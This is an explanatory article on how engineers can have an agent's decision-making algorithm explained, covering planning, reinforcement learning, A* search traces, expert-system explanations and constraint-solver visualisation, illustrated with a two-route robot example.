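# Explaining an Agent's Decision-Making Algorithm to Engineers: Planning, Exploration and Credit Assignment

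## What does it mean to explain an agent's decision-making algorithm?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, each of which affects the situation it faces next. Examples include a delivery robot, a program that plays Go, and a controller that runs the cooling in a data centre. An agent's decision-making algorithm is the procedure that produces its actions. In some agents this is a planner, a program that searches through possible courses of action before the agent acts. In others it is the training procedure that shaped the agent's behaviour over many attempts, together with the computation the trained system performs when it acts.

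Explaining an agent's decision-making algorithm means describing how the algorithm got from a problem to a decision. This differs from explaining the decision ("the robot turned left to reach the lift") and from explaining the problem ("the stairs are dangerous for a robot on wheels"). Engineers have the most obvious use for this explanation because they can change the algorithm if they dislike what they learn about it.

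### A robot with two routes

A robot can take one of two routes to a goal. The short route takes two moves, but the second ends in a fall with probability 0.2. The safe route takes four moves, with no risk of a fall. Each move gives a reward of −1. Reaching the goal adds 10, while a fall subtracts 10 and ends the attempt. Early and late rewards count equally.

| Route | Outcome | Probability | Total reward |
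|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Arrives | 0.8 | −2 + 10 = 8 |
| Short | Falls | 0.2 | −2 − 10 = −12 |
| Safe | Arrives | 1 | −4 + 10 = 6 |

The short route averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−12) = 4, and the safe route averages 6. The safe route is better, even though the short one does better four times in five. If the probability of a fall is p, the short route averages 8 − 20p, so it is better whenever p is below 0.1.

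This small problem illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. A state is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's position and whether it has fallen. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and this robot has a real choice only at the start. The model is the description a planner uses of the states, the actions and their effects, and the costs or rewards. It can be wrong about the world. A plan is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the start to the goal. A policy is more general than a plan because it gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state, including states the agent may never reach.

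An episode is one attempt from beginning to end. The return is the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, and a value is the expected return from a state or from taking a particular action in a state. At the start, the action "take the short route" has value 4 and the action "take the safe route" has value 6. Halfway along the short route the value is 5, because the return from there no longer includes the penalty for the first of the two moves. When the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, as they do here, researchers call the problem a Markov decision process, or MDP.

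A robot that has the model can plan. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes planning at decision time, in which the agent searches over possible futures from its current state, scores them, and takes the first action of the best one. It then searches again from the state it reaches. This fits each decision to the current situation, but it is slow because every step needs a new search.

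A robot without the model can learn by reinforcement. It tries the routes, observes the rewards and adjusts its policy to favour the choices that have brought more reward. Over many attempts, its estimates should settle near 4 for the short route and near 6 for the safe route, provided it keeps trying both. Many systems combine the two approaches. Some learn a model from experience and then plan with it. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses a trained network to guide a search, then uses the search results to train the network further.

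### The decisions, the algorithm and the environment

Suppose an engineer wants to know why the robot took the short route, which was the worse choice on the figures above. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that could be explained, each giving a different account of the robot's behavior: the decision sequence and the factors that led to it, the operation of the decision-making algorithm, and the environment in which the agent acts.

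An explanation of the decision sequence might be that the robot took the short route because it reaches the goal in two moves instead of four, which saves 2. An explanation of the environment might be that the robot's model put the probability of a fall at 0.05, and at that probability the short route is worth 7. An explanation of the algorithm might be that the planner simulated each route five times and none of the trips on the short route ended in a fall, so it estimated that route's value at 8.

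All three are reasonable explanations, but they lead to different repairs. If the model's probability was wrong, the planner worked correctly and the engineer should correct the probability. If the model was right but the planner drew too few samples, changing the model won't help, and the engineer should run more simulations. The remark about saving two moves is true in both cases, so it doesn't help the engineer choose between the repairs.

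What counts as "the algorithm" depends on the kind of agent. In *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report of a September 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, the planning researchers list the structure of the search tree, the choice and role of heuristics, and the circumstances that trigger replanning. A search tree records the states and actions a planner considered, with the numbers it attached to them. A heuristic guides the search by estimating the remaining cost from a state to the goal. For reinforcement learning, Baier and colleagues, whose paper grew out of the seminar, name exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain outcomes to learn from them, and credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward.

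The discount factor shows that the borders between the objects are not perfectly sharp. It is a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Baier and colleagues treat it as part of the environment, within the MDP, but an engineer running a training job is more likely to regard it as one of the algorithm's settings. The two-route example has no discount (γ = 1). With a discount, the short route is worth −1 + 5γ and the safe route −1 − γ − γ² + 9γ³, so the robot switches to the short route when γ is below about 0.87. If a robot takes the short route because someone set γ to 0.8, the engineer needs to know about that setting, whether it is classed as part of the environment or the algorithm.

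### The algorithm as a mapping

An older formal version makes the division more exact. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write planning as

𝔸 : Π × τ ↦ π

Here Π is the problem: the states, the actions, and a function that gives the next state and the cost for each action in each state. τ is a property the solution must have, such as soundness (the plan reaches the goal) or optimality (no other plan does better). The algorithm 𝔸 takes the problem and the property and returns π, a plan or policy. In this version, every action has only one possible result, so modeling the robot's risky move requires the probabilistic extension that MDPs provide.

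On this account, an explanation starts from the question "why π?" or "why not π′?" A "why this and not that?" question is called contrastive, and the rejected alternative π′ is called the foil. An explanation succeeds if the person who asked can then verify either that the algorithm would not have returned the foil for this problem and this property, or that it could have, but π is at least as good.

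If an operator asks why a robot chose the safe route instead of the short one, the answer is that the safe route has an expected return of 6 and the short one 4. This answer doesn't depend on how the planner searched, and the same answer would hold for any planner that found the optimum. Chakraborti and colleagues call this kind of explanation model-based, or algorithm-agnostic. An algorithm-based explanation instead goes through the steps that the algorithm 𝔸 took.

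When a robot's behavior looks wrong, engineers can easily overlook the required property τ. Suppose an engineer expected the best route but configured the planner to return any route that can reach the goal. The robot may then take the short route even though the model and the search have no faults, because the engineer specified the wrong τ.

Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish three audiences. End users, such as a robot's human teammates, work with the system or are affected by its plans. Domain designers build the model the planner works on, and algorithm designers develop the planning methods. In this scheme, algorithm-based explanations are only for algorithm designers, while model-based ones are for end users and domain designers. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) repeats this division almost unchanged, with algorithm-based explanations for experts and for debugging.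 Whether the division gives engineers what they need is disputed.

### The technical end-user

That list of audiences leaves out the technical end-user, meaning an engineer, developer or operator who can read about states, costs and rewards and who may change the system. One example is a robotics engineer who downloads a planner, writes the model of the warehouse, sets the number of simulations, and gets called when the robot falls. This engineer did not invent the search method and may never read all of its source code, yet has to answer for what it does. Baier and colleagues write of explaining the algorithm to "more technical end-users", where the earlier seminar report had only "end-users".

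Researchers discuss debugging more than any other use of explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for both checks before an agent's release and investigations after something has gone wrong. They distinguish it from "teaming", where people and agents need explanations to coordinate their work. They also warn that an explanation that helps a researcher find a fault may not help an end user judge how far to trust the agent.

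*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark of agents that researchers have broken on purpose. One agent collects treasure on a grid but has a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it settles for small treasures close by. Another learned from clipped rewards, a common training technique that here removes the difference between a large treasure and a small one. A third controls the cooling of a data centre with a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The first two agents could behave much alike, since both undervalue the large treasure, but they need entirely different repairs. The benchmark would score an explanation method by how well the agent performs after a repair that relied on it. This standard suits engineers because it counts a fault as understood when an engineer can fix it. Rachum and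 colleagues have published the design but no results yet.

Knowing how the planner chooses also helps an engineer tune it. The planner that simulates each route five times will pick the short route whenever all five trips along it succeed, which has a probability of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. With twenty simulations per route, and ties going to the safe route, it wrongly picks the short route only if it sees at most one fall in twenty, which happens about 7% of the time. An engineer who knows that the planner averages simulated trips can weigh that improvement against four times the computing, whereas one who knows only that the robot "preferred the shorter path" has no reason to change the number of simulations.

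An explanation can also show that the whole method is wrong for the job. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which an agent chooses twice between going up and going down. Going down first leads to a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, one action gives a reward of 30 and the other gives nothing, and in the other state these rewards are reversed. A planner that fixes both actions in advance expects a reward of 15 from either plan that starts with "up", so it goes down and gets 20. A planner that can observe its new state before choosing the second action goes up and gets 30 every time. Both planners have the same correct model and the same aim, so improving the model would not close the gap of 10. The engineer needs to know that the first planner commits to its second action too early.

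An explanation can also help engineers decide whether to deploy the agent at all. Rachum and colleagues discuss faults that involve no bug in the code, such as a cooling agent that learned its policy in summer and has to work in winter, or a traffic-light controller that learned at off-peak demand and has to handle rush hour. Such an agent may pass every test its developers thought to run. An engineer who knows how the agent learned its policy, and from what experience, at least knows which further tests to ask for.

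### Three things "the algorithm" can mean

An engineer who asks how the algorithm reached a decision may be asking about a general method, one run of that method, or the computation inside a trained network. An answer about one of these is often useless for the others.

The general method is the algorithm as a textbook describes it. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, plans by repeated simulation and gives more simulations to actions that look promising. An engineer who knows this can predict that a robot running few simulations can easily miss rare accidents. Because this knowledge applies to every robot that uses the method, it cannot explain why one robot took the short route on Tuesday afternoon.

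The engineer needs to examine the particular run for that. The seminar report's working group on simulation distinguishes two easily confused kinds of uncertainty. Environmental uncertainty comes from the world, such as whether the robot will fall. Algorithmic uncertainty comes from the planner's own random draws, so the same planner with the same inputs may recommend different actions under different random seeds (the numbers that start off a random-number generator). Two copies of the five-simulation planner, identical except for the seed, can send two robots down different routes. Each route depends on what the planner happened to sample in that run, and if nobody logged the samples or the seed, the engineer may be unable to recover the explanation. Training also involves random choices, so a second training run of the same code may produce a different policy.

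A trained network raises a further difficulty, because an engineer can know exactly how training works and still not know what the network computes when it sends the robot down the short route. *Reinforcement Learning* formally distinguishes the learning algorithm, which updates a policy's numerical parameters, from the policy, which uses those parameters to pick actions. People wrote the learning algorithm and can read it line by line, but the parameters come from training. The network might be reacting to some feature of the scene near the start, or it might be doing something like comparing the two routes. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, as the same work notes, an agent that can learn to reach any goal requiring several steps must have implicitly learned a model of its world, whether or not its designers gave it one.

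Researchers disagree about how to classify explanations of trained networks. Some take a recurrent network (a network with a memory) that has learned a policy and extract a Moore machine from it, which is a small diagram of internal states with an output attached to each. Chakraborti and colleagues count this as an explanation of the algorithm, while Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts it as an explanation of the policy. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. There is no category for the learning algorithm, and Saulières notes that the field has no agreed way of classifying its methods.

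The disagreement is only partly about words. A diagram can reproduce every action a network takes but use a different procedure to reach them. It would then describe the policy perfectly without faithfully explaining the network's computation, because a faithful explanation matches what the algorithm actually computed, whether or not it sounds convincing. The diagram may be enough for someone who wants to predict the robot's next move. An engineer who plans to retrain the network, or to run it in a building it has never seen, has more reason to care about the difference, since two procedures that have agreed on every state so far can choose different actions in a new one.

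## When does an engineer need the algorithm explained, and not only the plan?

Most research on explaining plans leaves out how the planner works. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) argues for this omission on the grounds that retelling an algorithm's steps in plain language is generally not what an explanation requires. Many planners pick each action because it reduces the estimated distance to the goal, which they compute on a simplified version of the problem. Someone who asks why the robot did something learns almost nothing from the reply that it got the robot closer to the goal, since the same reply fits nearly every action such a planner picks. On this view, people ask because they think the system has knowledge that they lack.

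To judge a plan, an engineer usually needs to know something about the problem. Fox and colleagues give the example of a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. Demand at the evening peak would be so high that the network would have no flexibility left, so the planner had to make the change while the load was light. An operator who knows this can judge the plan without an explanation of the search.

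When the person has an alternative in mind, Fox and colleagues propose trying it out. The software follows the plan up to the point of disagreement, inserts the person's action, plans again from there and compares the costs of the two plans. The planner may undo the inserted action and go back to its first plan, so the software may have to forbid a return to the earlier state. In the two-route example, inserting "take the short route" gives an expected return of 4, against 6 for the original plan. This comparison answers the person's question without quoting the planner's heuristic values, which most users have no way to interpret.

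Chakraborti and colleagues reserve explanations of the algorithm for algorithm designers for a similar reason. Anyone who has the model can check a plan's properties, however the planner found it. Modelling conventions support the same division. A planning model describes what actions are possible and contains no hints about how to plan, so the engineer who writes it does not have to understand the planner.

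This is a good argument about one job, deciding whether to accept a plan. An engineer who only has to approve the robot's route needs no more than the comparison of 6 with 4.

### How people explain a worse plan

There is some evidence that people naturally explain plans in terms of the problem. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people online and gave each of them four planning problems in plain English, with the best plan for each. The problems involved a delivery round, a satellite, a building project and a planetary rover. The researchers then described a restriction that made the plan worse or the problem unsolvable, and asked the participants to explain why. They asked two questions per problem and collected 160 explanations.

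In the delivery problem, a driver must take meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer, and the meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. One question was why the job takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. A good answer mentions the spoilage limit, which forces the driver to go to the butcher before the grocer. The researchers tested reasons like this by removing the relevant feature from a formal version of the problem and checking whether the two plans became equally good. They call this removal an abstraction.

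Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94%) contained at least one reason that the researchers could turn into an abstraction. They classed 123 explanations as causal and 37 as only describing how the plans differed. Participants were less reliable at identifying which causes mattered. Of the 265 abstractions, 159 removed the whole difference in quality between the plans, 58 removed part of it and 48 had no effect. In the satellite problem, for example, several participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite can do this alongside other work. Only 71 of the 151 explanations rested on a single abstraction, although Krarup and colleagues had expected all of them to.

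These results support Fox and colleagues on what an explanation of a plan should contain, but they do not show that explanations of the algorithm are unnecessary. The original plans were always optimal, so participants had no occasion to explain the algorithm, as they might have if a planner had stopped too early and produced a poor plan. The results are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the tests treat the 160 explanations as independent, although each participant wrote eight.

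### When the model does not settle the answer

Fox and colleagues describe most planners as deterministic and repeatable. Monte Carlo tree search usually isn't, because it relies on random simulations. Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, argue that this kind of planning does not fit the division into explanations of the algorithm, the model and the plan. An agent with limited time usually has to act before its search has found the best action, so an explanation that ignores the search cannot fully account for the decision. Two runs on the same problem may also build different search trees and produce different actions. For example, two independent runs of the five-simulation planner with the same model produce different actions about 44% of the time.

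Baier and Kaisers accept the objection to retelling every step, but they still explain the algorithm. Their prototype, which answers typed questions about moves in two board games, summarises where the search put its effort. It might report that the search examined one action thoroughly and another only briefly, because the second looked less promising, and that its estimate for the second is therefore less certain. An engineer can act on such a summary, for example by giving the second action more simulations.

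The same argument applies to a deterministic planner, which can return the same poor plan every time if its time limit is short. Fox and colleagues note that several planners for problems with durations and quantities can minimise a plan's duration, while almost none can optimise other measures, such as total cost. Suppose an engineer suggests a plan with a lower total cost than the planner's, and a separate checking program confirms that it works and that its cost is lower. The comparison shows that the engineer is right, but it doesn't explain why the planner returned the worse plan, which the engineer needs to know to prevent it from happening again.

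An engineer also needs the algorithm explained when the planner returns no plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* points out that the problem may have no solution, or the planner may have reached its limits before finding out whether one exists. If a warehouse robot reports that it cannot reach a shelf, the map may be missing a doorway, or the search may have run out of time. The engineer would fix the map in the first case, and allow more time or improve the search in the second. For hybrid systems, which mix continuous quantities such as battery charge with discrete choices, no general procedure can always decide whether a plan exists.

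Software can sometimes settle the matter by producing a certificate of unsolvability, a checkable proof that no sequence of actions reaches the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues regard such certificates as too complicated for end users but useful for debugging. A valid certificate shows that the planner was right to report no plan, so the engineer can look for the problem in the model. Without one, the engineer needs to know whether the search examined every reachable state or stopped before it had.

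Performance problems are the clearest case. Two planners can return the same route from the same model, one after a second and the other after an hour, and an engineer can't learn why by studying the route. Fox and colleagues say explainable planning should address questions of this kind, such as whether ten more minutes of planning would give a significantly better plan. In the two-route example, more simulations make a wrong choice less likely, but an engineer needs to know how the planner samples to work out by how much. Even constraint programmers who prefer not to watch their solver work have a reason to do so when it is too slow.

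### What expert systems could not explain

The distinction between explaining an answer and explaining the procedure behind it goes back to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics in the 1970s. Its developers gave it the ability to explain its actions because, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues write in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, experts and nonexperts alike are more likely to accept a program that can do so.

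When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Typing WHY three times produces three rules, each an accurate report of what the algorithm was doing. The first connects being a compromised host to a suppressed immune system, the second concerns steroids, and the third treats steroid use as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria as causes of meningitis.

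Clancey wanted to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that the printed trace left out the strategy. One rule checks that a patient is over 17 before asking about alcoholism. The check avoids a pointless question about a child's drinking, but the rule doesn't record that purpose. On a larger scale, MYCIN narrowed its diagnosis from infection to meningitis, then to bacterial meningitis and finally to particular bacteria. Teachers of medicine describe such strategies to their students, but in MYCIN the strategy was only implicit in how the rules and their clauses fitted together.

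Other parts of MYCIN's behavior reflected no strategy. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). A physician could easily invent a clinical justification for that order, but it would be false, because the order came only from the numbering.

Clancey's remedy was a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately in general rules. One rule was to consider the common causes of a disease, and a later one was to pursue unusual causes. Building the system took many hours with the people who had written the original rules, because they had to help work out what the clauses were for. Engineers who inherit a program whose control decisions nobody wrote down may face the same work.

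Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found a different fault in printed traces. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor recommended doses of a heart drug and explained itself by translating its code into English. For a patient with a thyroid condition, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. A physician would have to guess that the program was about to lower the dose. The program also could not explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose, because the programmer had used that medical knowledge to write the code but had not needed to include it.

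Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, used an automatic programmer to write the advisor from a store of medical facts and treatment principles. It recorded how each general goal became a piece of code, and used that record to justify what the advisor did. This gives a physician a much better answer, but an engineer may still want the bookkeeping that Swartout considered confusing, because those lists are the place to look if the advisor lowers a dose for a condition the patient does not have.

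Chandrasekaran (1990), in *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, distinguishes trace-based explanations, which connect a conclusion to the data in the case, from justifications of the system's knowledge and from strategic explanations, which describe how the system controlled its search. Suppose a medical program never considered portal hypertension, a circulatory disease. The strategic explanation is that it had already ruled out circulatory diseases in general and does not examine specific diseases in a category it has ruled out. If ruling out circulatory diseases was a mistake, the engineer now knows that the program also skipped every other disease in that category. Chandrasekaran, Tanner and Josephson (1989), in *Explaining control strategies in problem solving*, say the usual methods of building such systems make strategic explanations difficult because they express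 knowledge and control at too low a level.

Chandrasekaran also separates explanations that draw on a record of the system's reasoning from those that someone constructs afterwards to make the conclusion plausible. A mathematical proof is the second kind, since it can convince a reader without retracing how the mathematician found the theorem. Similarly, a model-based explanation of a plan can establish that the safe route is best even if the planner found it by luck.

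Planning researchers later treated the older work as mostly a debugging aid for experts. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues write in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that it explained the "how" of a decision, while model-based explanations give the "why". MYCIN's rule numbering is a counterexample to this distinction. When the numbering alone determined the order of MYCIN's questions, explaining why it asked about alcoholism first required describing how the program worked.

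### A test for engineers

The model alone does not explain an answer if a correct solver, given the same model, could have returned a different one. A solver is correct here if it meets the requirement the engineer set, so whether the model is enough of an explanation depends on that requirement, as the two-route example shows.

| What the engineer asked for | Probability of a fall in the model | What a correct planner could return |
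|---|---|---|
| The best route | 0.2 | The safe route only |
| The best route | 0.1 | Either route, since both average 6 |
| Any route that can reach the goal | 0.2 | Either route |
| The route that does better in five simulations of each | 0.2 | Either route, depending on the samples |

The first row is the only one where the model fully explains why the robot took the safe route. If the robot took the short route in that case, the planner has a fault, and an engineer can use the model to detect the fault but not to find its cause. In the second row, the model explains why either route is acceptable, and the planner's tie-breaking rule explains which one the robot took. Even a simple tie-breaking rule can need explaining, for example when a whole fleet of robots breaks the tie the same way and blocks a corridor.

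An engineer can apply the test by rerunning the planner on the same model with a different random seed or more time, or by trying another planner. A different answer that still meets the requirement shows that the model alone did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that it did. Ten further runs of the five-simulation planner would all agree only about 2% of the time, so the engineer would almost certainly notice the problem. With twenty simulations per route, ten runs would all choose the safe route about 49% of the time, even though the planner still chooses wrongly in 7% of runs.

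The test also applies to failures. If one planner finds no plan and another finds a valid one from the same model, the engineer should examine the first planner's search. The test does not cover speed or memory. If a planner takes an hour to find the only best route, the model fully explains the route, but an engineer who has to make the planner faster still needs to know what it did during that hour.

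## How can the work of a heuristic-search planner be shown and checked?

A heuristic-search planner keeps a queue of states it has reached but not yet explored. It takes the most promising state from the queue, finds the states that each available action leads to, adds them to the queue, and repeats. An engineer who knows how the planner ranks states and when it stops can often explain a strange plan.

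### Two planners on the same map

Most planners of this kind assume that every action has one known result, so an engineer who wants to run one on the two-route example has to turn the risk of a fall into a cost. Every move already has a cost of 1. A fall replaces a reward of 10 with a penalty of 10, a loss of 20, and has probability 0.2, so the engineer adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the cost of the risky move. The total cost is then 6 for the short route and 4 for the safe route. Subtracting these from the reward of 10 gives the same expected returns as before, 4 for the short route and 6 for the safe one.

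The engineer chooses a heuristic, h, that counts the moves left on the quickest way to the goal and adds nothing for risk. Its value is 2 at the start, 1 halfway along the short route, and 3 after the first move of the safe route. The robot cannot turn back once it has chosen a route.

A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968, is the most common heuristic-search algorithm for finding optimal plans. For each state it computes

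f = g + h

where g is the lowest cost at which it has reached the state so far. The sum f estimates the cost of a complete route through the state, and A* always takes the state with the lowest f.

| Step | State taken from the queue | g | h | f | Still in the queue, with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0 | 2 | 2 | Short route after 1 move (2), safe route after 1 move (4) |
| 2 | Short route after 1 move | 1 | 1 | 2 | Safe route after 1 move (4), goal (6) |
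| 3 | Safe route after 1 move | 1 | 3 | 4 | Safe route after 2 moves (4), goal (6) |
| 4 | Safe route after 2 moves | 2 | 2 | 4 | Safe route after 3 moves (4), goal (6) |
| 5 | Safe route after 3 moves | 3 | 1 | 4 | Goal (4) |
| 6 | Goal | 4 | 0 | 4 | Nothing |

A* examines the short route first and finds a way to the goal by step 2, at a cost of 6. It continues because it stops only when the goal comes to the front of the queue, and the safe route, with an f of 4, might still be cheaper. At step 5 it reaches the goal again, at a cost of 4, and returns the safe route.

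Greedy best-first search keeps the same kind of queue but ranks it by h alone. It takes the start, then the state halfway along the short route (h = 1, against 3 on the safe route), then the goal (h = 0). It returns the short route, at a cost of 6. It takes three states from the queue instead of six, and engineers often accept worse plans to search fewer states.

Both planners had the same model and the same heuristic, so the difference comes from the algorithm. Greedy search ignores g, which includes the penalty for falling. An engineer who saw the robot take the short route might raise the penalty from 4 to 400, but the robot would still take that route. The trace shows why, since greedy search compared only the heuristic values 1 and 3. The trace is also easy to reproduce, because both algorithms do the same thing on every run if they break ties in a fixed way, unlike planners that rely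 on random samples.

A* returns a lowest-cost route if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the true remaining cost. Suppose A* takes the goal from the queue at a cost of C. Every state still in the queue then has an f of at least C, and since h does not overestimate, no route through those states can cost less than C. In *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026) turned this argument into a computer-checked proof for finite graphs. They note that on infinite graphs, A* can fail to find an existing route even with a perfect heuristic.

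The guarantee can fail in ways that the plan alone does not reveal. If someone enters an h of 6 instead of 3 for the first state of the safe route, its f becomes 7, so A* takes the goal from the queue at a cost of 6 and returns the short route. If a programmer makes A* stop as soon as it first reaches the goal, it stops at step 2 and also returns the short route. The state of the queue distinguishes these faults from each other and from greedy search.

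| Why the robot took the short route | The safe route's first state when the planner stopped |
|---|---|
| The planner was greedy | In the queue with h = 3, and the planner had not computed f |
| The heuristic overestimated | In the queue with f = 7 |
| A* stopped too early | In the queue with f = 4, below the 6 of the route it returned |

### Drawing the search

Several tools draw this kind of record. One is *WEB PLANNER* (Magnaguagno, Pereira and colleagues, 2017), an online editor for planning problems that also draws the search as a tree. Each node is a state and each line is an action. The colours run from blue for states the heuristic estimates are far from the goal to red for states it estimates are close. Pointing at a node shows the facts that hold there. The tool draws a tree even when the planner finds no plan.

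The colours can show when a heuristic suits a problem poorly. Web Planner's greedy search uses a simple heuristic that counts the differences between a state and the goal. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a solver has to build and dismantle partial towers several times, so the colours swing back and forth instead of moving steadily towards red. In some other problems, the tree stays blue until the goal appears, which means the heuristic gave the search almost no guidance. In the two-route example, the same colouring would make the short route look warm and the safe route cold. That would explain the greedy planner's choice, but a colour based on h would not show that the next move on the short route costs 5.

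Four students on a planning course, two of them new to the planning language, used Web Planner to describe a role-playing game and then answered a survey. One said the pictures had helped to find missing preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action is possible. This shows that the tool can help someone find a fault in a model, but four students are too few to show how often it does.

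Web Planner displays the heuristic's values without explaining where they come from. *A Planning.Domains Plugin for Heuristic Visualization* (Aspinall, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that shows the calculation. A user opens one state and gets a graph of facts and actions, each with its intermediate value, and can click through the steps. The tool covers the additive heuristic, which estimates the cost of each goal condition separately and adds the results. If one action achieves two conditions, the heuristic can count its cost twice and overestimate, so an engineer who combines it with A* loses the guarantee of an optimal plan. The engineer can use the graph to see where the extra cost came from.

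Other planners search through partial plans instead of states. Ulm University's *PANDA plan space visualizer* draws a tree of these partial plans. For each one, it lists the changes that led to it and the flaw that each change repaired. Heidelberg University's *PlanViz* instead draws the structure of the problem, such as which variables affect which others. An engineer can use it to check a model, but it does not record what a planner did.

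All the search viewers work poorly on large searches. A robot with three possible actions at each of 20 moves has about 3.5 billion possible sequences, and even a good heuristic may leave millions of states to explore. Aspinall and colleagues avoid generating the whole tree by creating states only when the user opens them, but they found that even the graph for a single state becomes hard to understand in larger problems. Shrinking the picture doesn't help much, because the engineer still has to know where to look.

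Constraint programmers have worked on this problem for longer. They describe a task as variables, each with a set of possible values, and constraints on how those values may combine. A solver alternates between choosing values and propagation, which removes values that the constraints have ruled out. Its choices form a search tree, so its users face much the same difficulty as users of planners. *Visual search tree profiling* (Shishmarev, Mears and colleagues, 2015) presents a tool for finding suspicious parts of large trees. It can collapse every branch smaller than a chosen size, so that the branches that took most of the effort stand out. It can also find branches with the same outline, and merge the trees of two runs to show where they differ.

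Shishmarev and colleagues use the example of a problem in which golfers play in groups over several rounds, and no two golfers may play together twice. The tool found many branches of the same shape. The decisions leading to them differed only in the order of the groups within a round, which does not matter, so the solver was repeating the same work. With five groups in a round, it could in principle do so for 120 orders. The researchers added a constraint that fixes the order of the groups. The engineer can then run the comparison again, or follow a bookmarked path in the new tree, to check that the repeated branches have gone.

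### What users of solvers wanted to see

The best study of how technical users want to see a search also comes from constraint programming. In *What do Constraint Programming Users Want to See?*, Goodwin, Mears and colleagues (2017) invited 52 people they considered experts to complete an online questionnaire, and 32 did. They then held a one-day workshop for 10 people and later showed prototype displays to six of them. Nearly all the questionnaire respondents described themselves as researchers, and 10 developed solvers or modelling languages, so engineers who only use a solver probably understand it less well than these results suggest.

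Twenty of the 32 said they understood well or very well what their program was doing while it ran, which was more than the researchers had expected. When asked in the questionnaire which part was particularly unclear, 10 named propagation and the solver itself. One wrote that how the more complex constraints work is "often a blackbox". Others did not understand how constraints, variables and the search strategy affected one another.

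The questionnaire listed five things people try when a program performs badly: switching solvers, switching search strategies, changing the model, trying a simpler version of the problem, and tracing the execution. All 32 respondents changed the model, and most rated this very useful. On average, they rated tracing the hardest of the five to do and its effect the hardest to measure. Seven respondents described other methods, mostly writing their own code to collect statistics or draw pictures. These seven had more experience than average and reported understanding their programs better.

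Nearly everyone wanted more statistics, and many wanted better pictures, but some doubted that they needed to watch the solver. One respondent valued the separation of the model from the search and usually tried not to monitor the execution closely. Another said the solver's behavior might be unclear but didn't consider this a problem. A third often wondered whether pictures helped or hindered building better models. These views resemble the argument of Fox and colleagues, but these respondents could have followed the solver's steps.

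At the workshop, the researchers asked participants what they would like to do, know and see when a program does not run as expected. Questionnaire respondents had mostly asked for an overview of the search and a way to inspect its details. Workshop participants made more requests for automation, such as software that finds bottlenecks or redundant constraints and suggests changes. They also wanted to change the model from within the display. Many of them wanted the software to diagnose the problem, but users of the prototypes that followed still had to work out a diagnosis from a picture.

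All six people who saw the prototypes liked the main display, which draws the search tree as stacked bars. Each bar's length shows how long a decision stayed in force, and its colour shows which variable the solver was deciding. This is weak evidence that the display helps, because the participants watched annotated videos of two cases that had gone well and did not use the tool on their own problems.

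### A slow search, traced to the solver

One of those cases concerns finding a shortest addition chain for a number N. An addition chain starts with 1 and ends with N, and every number after the first is the sum of two earlier numbers, which may be the same. For 53, one of the shortest chains is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 48, 52, 53.

The model had one list of variables for the numbers in the chain and two more lists recording which earlier numbers to add. It ran much more slowly than a program written specially for the task. Goodwin and colleagues worked with a constraint programmer and the open-source solver Chuffed to find out why.

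The researchers first drew the search tree, which was lopsided, with long branches. The colours showed that the solver kept returning to the same variable. The solver was trying the possible values for a number in the chain one at a time, and each failed immediately. This matched the model's search strategy, which was to go through the numbers in order and try the smallest values first, so the researchers suspected the strategy.

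They first set the solver to split each set of possible values instead of trying the values one at a time, so that one failure could rule out several. This improved the search. They then set it to choose which earlier numbers to add, instead of choosing the chain's numbers directly. The best version tried the largest values first, which tends to produce short chains early.

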